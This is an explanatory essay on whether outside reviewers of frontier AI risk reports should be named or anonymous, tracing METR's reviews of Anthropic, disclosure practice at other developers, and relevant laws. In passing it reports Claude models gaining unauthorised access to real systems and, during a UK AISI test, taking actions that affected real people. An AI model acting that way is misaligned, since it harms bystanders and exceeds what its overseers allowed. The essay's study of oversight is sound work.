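# Should external reviewers of frontier AI safety cases be named or anonymous?

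## What external reviewers do and the degrees of being named

External reviewers of frontier AI are people outside a developer who assess its evidence and arguments about the safety of its most capable models. The developer usually chooses the reviewers, shows them material that the public will never see, and lets them publish some account of their conclusions. The practice is new and has few settled rules. One open question is how much the public should learn about who the reviewers are.

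In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a partly redacted report on the risks its models pose. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version and a good deal of other internal data, and in November it told the public how far to believe one part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

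Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what redactions can leave out. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure might be higher.

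So a lot depends on the judgment of METR and of whoever at METR did the work. The only byline on the November review is "METR". Sixteen days earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the same document, also for METR, under their own names in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

### What there is to review

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model couldn't do such damage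 even if it tried, and the evidence is test results and a report from an external red team. The scope covers how people will access the model and allows for later improvements up to a stated margin, beyond which the developer must write a new case.

The system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. Critics of safety cases in other industries complain that these cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

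A **risk report** is broader than a safety case. It is a developer's account of the risks its models pose, the safeguards in place and the evidence on both sides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months and explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A safety case argues for one conclusion about one system, whereas a risk report can cover several models, and the developer may end up admitting that some of them are dangerous. In practice the two overlap. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is effectively a safety case, set out as a series of numbered claims that starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such reports still rely largely on self-reporting, as the research group GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,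 and this is the main reason for wanting outsiders to read them.

A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. It supplies evidence for both kinds of document, but drawing a conclusion from it can require judgment. In a pre-deployment evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did well enough that METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded, based partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

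### What the outsider does with it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several kinds of outside work. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring to check the results. They can examine whether the method is sound, for example whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can check the whole argument, from test results to conclusion, for weak inferences. They can also run their own tests instead of the developer's, including attempts to break the safeguards.

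Judging an argument takes more skill than it might seem. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises that survey in detail. On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%. Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic went back to them. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

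METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report: its own test results, and the lack of any credible account, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. It is useful for a reviewer to say that a conclusion is right but the case for it is inadequate, but readers have to trust that the reviewer knew enough to judge both.

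Anthropic also asks reviewers to comment on what its redactions cover, whether the stated reasons hold up, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's is fair, and whether any redacted material bears on the reviewer's disagreements. Reviewers must do this without revealing that material. They need both the redacted and unredacted versions, which METR had for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The public cannot repeat the comparison because it sees only the redacted version.

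Buck, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong and works at the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Testers generate facts. Someone who reads a risk report and judges whether it holds up is analysing evidence, often evidence that nobody else may see, and passes on a conclusion without the private facts. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but says no insult is meant.

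The more a developer redacts from a review, the more the reviewer's identity matters. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing as an evaluator at METR, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but wants them to have the evidence they need to form their own view of the hard scientific calls. If a reviewer can publish nearly everything, a competent stranger can check the reasoning, and the name adds little. If the developer has redacted most of it, readers have to rely on the reviewer's competence and honesty, and they need some way to assess both.

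### Four questions inside the word "anonymous"

People who argue about "openness" in journal peer review can similarly misunderstand each other, because the word covers several practices. *What is open peer review?* (Ross-Hellauer, 2017) collected 122 definitions of "open peer review" and found 22 different combinations of features. The relevant features here are **open identities**, where reviewers and authors know each other's names, and **open reports**, where the journal publishes the text of the reviews. A journal can adopt either without the other. Open identities are supposed to make reviewers accountable, while open reports let readers use what the reviewers wrote.

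"Anonymous" causes the same trouble in frontier AI. Four questions have to be asked separately.

A review may name a person or only an organisation. Readers can look up an organisation's track record and funders, but its name alone does not tell them whether the person who wrote the verdict used to work for the developer. METR has used both approaches. Its November review was unsigned, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of public models that it published two weeks later, carries eleven individual names.

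A reviewer's name can be hidden from the public, the developer, a regulator or the other reviewers. Hiding it from the public may spare the reviewer harassment, or awkwardness with a future employer. Hiding it from the developer guards against reprisal. Hiding it from a regulator adds little protection and makes it hard for anyone to discipline a careless reviewer. Hiding reviewers' names from one another is meant to stop them from converging on a shared view before each has formed one.

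Reviewers can be named at different times. A reviewer's name can stay secret during the review, so that nobody lobbies them, and appear with the published text. It can also stay secret at publication and come out some years later, when the models are obsolete and the reviewer may have changed jobs. Late disclosure gives reviewers a reason to take care, but it doesn't help a reader who has to decide now whether to believe them.

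There are intermediate options between publishing a reviewer's unedited text and publishing nothing. For the pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the final wording. A reviewer who signs such a text vouches for its wording, but readers cannot tell from the signature what the unedited draft said.

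The answers combine into a handful of arrangements. Some of the examples below are hypothetical or come from journals.

| Arrangement | Who knows the individual's name | Text published? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reviewer | Everyone | Yes | The misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues |
| Organisation-named review | The organisation, and normally the developer | Yes | The November 2026 review by METR |
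| Private review | The developer and whoever receives the review | No | A confidential review for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's policy permits |
| Confidentially registered reviewer | A trusted body | Either | A traditional journal referee, whose name the editor keeps from authors and readers |
| Anonymous reviewer, known to the developer | The developer | Either | Hypothetical: a company publishes an outside expert's findings and withholds the name |
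| Anonymous reviewer, unknown to the developer | Nobody else | Yes | Hypothetical: someone tests a released model through an ordinary account and posts the results unsigned |

### The developer almost always knows

At a traditional journal, an editor picks the referee, passes on the manuscript and keeps the referee's name from the author. Frontier AI mostly has no such editor. Under its policy, Anthropic selects its own reviewers, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance. It binds them to confidentiality, gives them the documents and answers their questions. For the February 2026 report, a small METR team discussed the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. By October, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's, which it could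 not do without knowing who the team members were.

The rules on conflicts of interest support the same conclusion. Anthropic bars anyone who conducts a review, and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain, from holding a financial interest in the company or having family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Somebody has to check those ties for each person, and for now the natural candidates are the developer and the reviewer's own employer.

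When a review of this kind appears without names, it is normally the public that doesn't know who the reviewers are. The classic defence of anonymity in science is that it lets a junior researcher criticise a powerful one without fear, but this works only if the powerful researcher doesn't know who wrote the criticism. Anonymity can't protect a reviewer from Anthropic if Anthropic has vetted and briefed them. It can still protect them from strangers, journalists and perhaps other developers who might hire them one day.

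Keeping reviewers' identities from the developer would require an intermediary, perhaps a regulator, to assign reviewers and hold their names. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously, so even then the developer could often guess who the reviewers were. Reviewers also need to ask questions, which can suggest which team is asking. An intermediary could relay the questions, but this would take time, and Anthropic asks for public commentary within 30 days of sending a report.

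Under present arrangements, a reviewer who wants to stay hidden from the developer has to do without inside access. The hypothetical tester in the table's last row is in this position. Anyone with an account can probe a released model without asking permission, but a tester who sees no private evidence can't judge whether the redactions are fair or whether the internal survey was any good.

### Reviewers and whistleblowers

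The intuition that anonymity protects people who speak up comes largely from whistleblowing, in which an insider reports a problem without being asked. An external reviewer, by contrast, is an outsider whom the developer invited to look for problems, and everyone expects the reviewer to publish some.

Anthropic's policy treats staff who report breaches separately from external reviewers. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name, to more than one recipient. The company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. In March 2026 it posted an updated anti-retaliation policy, which gives employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. For external reviewers, the main policy sets out the expertise and independence they must have and what they may publish.

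An audience can also lose more when a reviewer is anonymous than when a whistleblower is. A whistleblower typically alleges a fact, such as that the company skipped a test or misreported a result. Investigators who know where to look can often confirm or refute it without learning who sent the tip. A reviewer mostly judges whether a body of evidence supports a conclusion, and when that evidence is secret, outsiders may have nothing to investigate except the reviewer.

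Anthropic lets reviewers publish concerns about its conduct during a review as long as they reveal no confidential information. A reviewer who found something alarming and could not describe it without revealing any would be in much the same position as an employee deciding whether to leak.

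## Who is named in reviews and tests of frontier models today

Anthropic's staff have sometimes put their names to its public safety arguments, but most of the outsiders who check those arguments have not. The pattern goes back to October 2025, when the company released a trial report on sabotage, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, but credits the outside review only to METR. METR's own 22-page document doesn't name anyone who worked on it.

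So readers can look up the careers of the two employees who checked the report, whose stake in the company is obvious, but not those of the outsiders, who were asked because they were independent.

### The 2025 pilot

The official review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report with its proposed redactions. At first the team could not discuss the material with the rest of METR, but Anthropic later let it share information with METR's other core staff. Anthropic made all the redacted text available to METR, to its own internal reviewers and to its technical employees more broadly (Anthropic, 2025).

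METR disclosed in a footnote that a few of its staff had commented on earlier drafts as individuals before the official review. It named neither them nor the reviewers, so readers can't tell whether the same people helped shape the report and then reviewed it.

METR also tried to verify what Anthropic told it. It sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5, and then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not publish the company's answers, so readers have to take the reviewer's word that the employee agreed with them. Neither the reviewer nor the employee is named.

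METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

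Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic checked the review before publication and made no changes. METR considered the check reasonable given how sensitive the material was. It had an informal understanding that the check was meant to prevent leaks and gave Anthropic no say over conclusions about risk.

By then the review had changed a good deal, because Anthropic and METR had exchanged drafts of both documents for two months. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Between the two versions, Anthropic addressed many of METR's points and METR added some new ones. The published review gives only the totals for the earlier version, so readers can't see which complaints METR dropped or judge whether it should have.

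### How the terms changed in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March and covering Claude Opus 4.6, also names no individuals. METR did fix the problem of the vanished drafts. It reviewed both the February 11 version of Anthropic's report and the March 3 revision, and published both reviews with a list of the differences. The later review has two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it.

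The nondisclosure agreement and the publication check remained, and this time METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication altogether. METR attributed the veto to the process still being a pilot and said it wanted future checks to cover only redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

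A developer's veto can matter even when it isn't used, because readers never learn of a review that the developer has blocked. Under the terms of this review, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. This reduced the danger of a hidden veto, because outsiders could have noticed if no review had appeared.

The March review also shows how much of the process was private. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the review marks the issues that METR dropped or downgraded because of the answers. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR objected that this meant little without an analysis of the cause. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, so readers of the review cannot see the explanation.

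Anthropic redacted five passages, and METR checked the stated reason for each. METR found that one of the four passages withheld as intellectual property contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

In May METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. As before, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version, named no individuals, and referred readers to the original. For the updated version, METR used non-public material, including some that Anthropic had shared for the previous review. Carrying knowledge over from one agreement to the next in this way is an advantage of using the same organisation again, but it makes it harder to tell what a particular verdict is based on.

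For METR's other large project that spring, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. According to METR's digest of the project (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR added that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

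As part of this work, one person from METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic. In its June progress report, METR (2026) calls this person only "a METR researcher". But 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a nonprofit that gives careers advice, names both the researcher and the people who led the project. So METR doesn't seem to have been keeping their identities secret. It probably regards its reviews as the organisation's work, and credits individuals elsewhere or leaves others to do so.

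The signed review of October 2026 was an exception. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After the company's feedback, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change any conclusion.

The unsigned November review drew on far more internal data and had much better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Six METR staff have the employee-like access, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

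The unsigned review was therefore deeper and freer than the one with three signatures. It is not clear why METR put names on one review and not the other. The size of the team might explain it, since three people can easily share a byline on a short document, but METR put eleven names on its evaluation of public models later in November.

Some benefits of outside access don't depend on whether reviewers are named. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real system. Anthropic found this case before METR had written anything about it.

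### The procedure in Anthropic's policy

METR's reviews grew out of agreements between two organisations, and Anthropic has since written a general procedure. In section 3.6 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8), Anthropic commits to "work toward" regular public review of its risk reports. It calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

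The firm obligation is much narrower. Anthropic must obtain an external review when two conditions hold at once:

- It has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, this means that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.
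- The public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether the conclusions are right.

The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that severe. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. The condition about the model has no such check, because it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. In November, METR took the view that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but that does not oblige Anthropic to do anything under this rule.

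Since version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request a review of all or part of a risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not made a request by the time of the August report, and said that in its place he would ask for one next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed an external review first among the things that could settle doubts about the report. METR later reviewed two of the report's sections, so outside scrutiny has not depended on the Trust.

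Once a review starts, Anthropic has to send the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

The 30-day deadline for public comments is only a request, and Anthropic does not have to wait for the comments. The chief executive and the responsible officer approve the report with whatever outside feedback is available at the time. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. METR's two reviews of the August report came out at least seven and nine weeks after it, and until the first appeared, readers had only the company's account.

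Anthropic asks reviewers to publish a written report of their findings. They must leave out confidential information, including intellectual property, national security matters and a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise, the policy lets them publish what they like.

This promise is hard to reconcile with the veto Anthropic still held over the October review, more than three months after version 3.4 took effect. The most likely explanation is that the company treated that review as a voluntary exercise on older terms. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and METR expected different terms in future. Even so, a reader who knew only the policy would have assumed the reviewers had more freedom than they did.

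Section 3.6 does not require reviewers to sign as individuals. Its rules on conflicts of interest apply to each person involved, but its rules on publication cover only the content of the review. Anthropic also usually seeks feedback on draft reports from "trusted external parties", and about once a year it will commission a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. The policy does not require Anthropic to name these outsiders, and their involvement may never become public.

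Anthropic's announcements also name organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

### Other developers

Most developers describe outside testing in a system card or model card, which they publish with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. In the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI thanked dozens of outside experts by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. The o1 system card of December 2024 still listed individual testers, alongside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. By the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI was counting more than 400 external testers and attributing the main outside assessments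 to organisations. METR has continued to test OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

Those long lists acknowledged people's help without implying that they endorsed the card. A reader of the GPT-4 card could learn that a certain chemist had tested the model, but usually not what the chemist had found or whether they agreed with OpenAI's summary of it. Under the later practice, readers learn less about the people but more about who is responsible for a particular finding, because an outside organisation often has its own section in the card or publishes its own report.

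Google now discloses more about who tests its models. In 2025, it said that independent external groups had tested its Gemini 2.5 models but did not name the groups. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the UK AI Security Institute and several firms, including Apollo Research. Meta named Apollo Research as an outside tester of its model Muse Spark in April 2026. Google and Meta were also among the four participants in METR's assessment that spring. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did not take part.

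In 2026, outside authors reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case under their own names, using only public material. The safety case, published in 2025, argued that the company's models were not yet capable of scheming, that is, of secretly pursuing their own goals against their developers' wishes. The reviewers had no inside access to lose, and anyone who doubted their reasoning could check the same sources. But they could not ask for the missing evidence, as METR did when it got Anthropic to correct its statement about training pressure.

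In these examples, individuals are named mostly in the reviews and tests where readers least need to know who did the work. The DeepMind reviewers worked from public documents and METR's eleven named evaluators tested public models, while Jurkovic and colleagues had little beyond one confidential report. METR named no individual reviewers when it published the reviews that drew on interviews, internal data or long private correspondence. There are too few cases to call this a rule, and nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

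### Government testers

Government bodies also test frontier models, usually by voluntary agreement with the developer. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments lists both, along with METR, as organisations that have tested its models. In November 2024, the two governments' institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the institutes' names, though AISI's research papers normally list their authors.

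A mishap in 2026 gives some idea of how this works when the tester's own conduct is in question. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities in a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident on August 4 and no longer leaves internet access on by default. It published a further report in October, on the same day as Anthropic's.

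The public could hold AISI to account without knowing who had configured the test. They could criticise the institution, which answered to a government department and could change its own procedures. The department can also find out who did the work and discipline them if necessary. A small nonprofit or consultancy answers to no minister, so naming only the organisation gives the public fewer ways to hold it to account.

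### What the law requires

The rules now in force or about to take effect mostly address whether outsiders took part rather than who they were. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could apparently comply by writing that two outside firms had tested the model, without naming either. SB 53 also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they describe and justify the redactions.

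New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, the state revised it to follow California's law closely, and it treats outside evaluators similarly. Some proposals for AI auditing would require a named person to sign an evaluation, but neither state does.

The European Union asks for more, though mostly in private. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They must give the European Commission's AI Office any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why no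 outsider took part. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The AI Office can therefore learn which organisations did the testing, and it could ask which people did it. This is the closest current rules come to confidential registration. But the Code does not create a register of individual reviewers, and officials who receive a report under an organisation's name may learn no more from it than any other reader would.

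Voluntary pledges are no more specific. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the pledge when it announced METR's new access.

| Review, test or rule | Individuals named | Organisation named |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 (Bowman and colleagues) | Four authors and two internal reviewers | Anthropic |
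| Outside review of the pilot, October 2025 (METR) | None | METR |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 (METR) | None | METR |
| Review of the automated research section, May 2026 (METR) | None | METR |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 (METR) | Project leads, by 80,000 Hours | METR |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Three reviewers | METR |
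| Review of the automated research section, November 2026 (METR) | None | METR |
| OpenAI system cards for GPT-4 and o1 | Many testers, mostly without their findings | Yes |
| OpenAI system card for GPT-5 | Main assessments credited to organisations | Yes |
| Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 | None | No |
| Google's launch of Gemini 3 | None | Yes |
| Outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case, 2026 | The authors | Not applicable |
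| Joint US and UK government evaluation, 2024 | None | Both institutes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not required | Not expressly required |
| EU Code of Practice | Not required | Through evaluators' reports to the AI Office, where available |

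## The three main positions and the arguments for each

People who want reviewers named often worry about careless or compromised reviewers, while people who want them anonymous often worry about frightened ones. A third position, which METR mostly follows in practice, is to name the reviewing organisation but not its staff.

Hardly anyone seems to have defended any of these positions at length for frontier AI. The fullest arguments come from medical journals, whose editors have debated signed reviews since at least the 1990s. Some arguments also come from safety engineering.

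### Publish the reviewer's name

The case for publishing individual names runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the reviewer instead, and a name lets them look up the reviewer's expertise and ties to the developer.
2. Reviewers take more care, and treat the work more fairly, when their own reputations are at stake.
3. If a review turns out to be wrong, someone should have to explain it, and the person who did the work is best placed to say what they saw and why they reached their conclusion.
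4. Reviewers can claim credit for good work only if others know it is theirs, and the prospect of credit attracts good reviewers.
5. Whoever publishes a review should therefore name the people who wrote it.

In *Opening up BMJ peer review*, Smith (1999) announced that the BMJ, a British medical journal, would start telling authors the names of their reviewers. Smith wrote that most medical journals withheld these names out of "custom not evidence", and gave evidence and an ethical argument for the change.

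One complaint was that reviewers abused their anonymity. *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, a BMJ editor's defence of signing, describes a review so rude or destructive that the editor could not send the original to the author. The American journal JAMA did not adopt signed reviews, but Drummond Rennie, then its deputy editor, wanted reviewers to sign because "with power comes responsibility" and a scientist who acts as a judge must not be arbitrary.

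The journal editors wanted signatures to restrain reviewers who were too harsh, but an AI developer's reviewers are more likely to be too gentle, since they depend on the company for access. If signing makes reviewers more polite, it may weaken a safety review even if it improves a journal. Rennie's point about arbitrary judgment still holds, because a reassuring review can be just as arbitrary as a hostile one.

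Ross-Hellauer and Görögh (2019), in *Guidelines for open peer review implementation*, write that naming reviewers could make conflicts of interest more apparent and make it easier for reviewers to claim credit. Credit may matter even more for reviewers of frontier AI safety cases than for journal reviewers. Someone who spends months reviewing confidential material can't publish most of what they learned, so a signed review may be the only public record of their work.

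Some of the claimed benefits of openness don't require naming reviewers. Glonti, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Journal editors’ perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals*, interviewed 56 editors, a few of whom named reviewers by default. One of them argued that openness keeps editors honest, because an editor would find it hard to publish a paper alongside two reviews that plainly recommend rejecting it. But unsigned reviews would embarrass the editor just as much. Similarly, anyone could read and quote METR's unsigned criticism of Anthropic's staff survey.

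Nobody appears to have published the whole argument as it applies to reviewers of frontier safety cases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues come closest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers, and for cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between the AI industry and auditing. Whoever enforces a cooling-off period has to know who the auditors are, but the public doesn't. The enforcer could be a body like the nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that they also propose, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

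Their paper also illustrates a limit of bylines. It has more than forty authors, but according to a note, none of them except Brundage necessarily endorses every claim. A reader who wanted to question someone about a particular paragraph would therefore have only one obvious person to ask.

### Withhold the name

Defenders of anonymity begin with the reviewer's situation:

1. Reviewers often depend on the people whose work they judge, or on those people's friends, for jobs, grants, collaboration or access.
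2. Those people can punish a critic in ways that are hard to prove, such as never calling again.
3. Reviewers who expect punishment soften their criticism, and some of the frankest candidates refuse the job.
4. People who know a company's secrets become targets for thieves and spies once outsiders learn who they are.
5. Whoever publishes a review should therefore keep the reviewers' names to themselves.

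Most of the editors in the study by Glonti and colleagues accept the argument about punishment. Of the 56 editors, 38 worked at journals that showed reviewers the authors' names but kept the reviewers' names secret. They said that reviewers and authors often compete for grants, collaborate, or both, and that anonymity makes reviewers "more frank" and "more critical". They also expected reviewers to be harder to find if reviews were signed.

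One editor had recently reviewed a paper by colleagues from the same region for a journal that named its reviewers. The editor thought the journal should reject the paper but "didn't dare suggest rejection", and instead hinted that it might not suit that section of the journal. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks a safety case's argument fails could write only that its scope needs clarifying, and readers would not know that the reviewer had a more serious objection.

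These are editors' impressions, and Glonti and colleagues warn that editors tend to project their own experience as reviewers onto the whole system. A randomised trial at the BMJ found that naming reviewers to authors had no important effect on the quality of reviews but led more people to decline to review, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes openness in life-science publishing.

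The argument about spies does appear in the literature on frontier AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from GovAI, considers how an outsider could check whether a company follows its safety framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. The paper describes four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with planned follow-up. Homewood and colleagues observe that keeping reviewers private makes them less of an "attack surface", or way in for attackers. They also think a confidential review would make managers and employees less wary of the reviewers and so more open with them.

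However, they make these points about the option of disclosing nothing, and they object that it gives outsiders no assurance. Even the most minimal approach they suggest has the company publicly acknowledge that a review took place. In the fullest, the company publishes a summary and shares detailed results privately with key stakeholders such as governments. Security is therefore one of several considerations they raise, and they don't use it to argue for anonymous reviews.

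The danger of leaks is real. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties. In their main example, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to break into Capital One's cloud storage. Hiding the reviewer's name from the public would not have prevented the break-in, because the reviewer carried it out. The paper's remedies for leaks include vetting reviewers much as the company vets new hires, tracking which files they read and having them work in dedicated document rooms. These all work whether or not the public knows who the reviewers are.

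Homewood and colleagues make this argument about firms, but it seems stronger for individual reviewers, who have personal phones and families to protect and lack a firm's resources for hiring a security team. But once METR has announced that its staff have access to Anthropic's internal data, a spy can find out who works at METR. Withholding the reviewers' names then hides only which employees to approach first. That gives some protection, but much less than keeping the review itself secret.

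### The dispute over anonymous critics of AI safety organisations

In 2023, people in AI safety argued about anonymous critics whose reviews nobody had requested. Two people writing as "Omega" published long evaluations of Redwood and of Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI alignment. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had no technical background. They chose organisations that had received large sums but little outside scrutiny, and they sent Conjecture a draft before publishing. They said they would have signed their names in an ideal world, but that doing so would be professionally unwise. They also warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

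One commenter demanded in a reply that Omega immediately disclose its funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, citing the right to face one's accuser. The commenter accepted that anonymous criticism can be useful and suggested a compromise that would amount to confidential registration: a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could check an anonymous critic's credentials and interests. The commenter had posted from a throwaway account, which another commenter took as a sign that the fear of reprisal was stronger than they had thought. Elsewhere on the forum, people doubted that retaliation was common and asked for examples.

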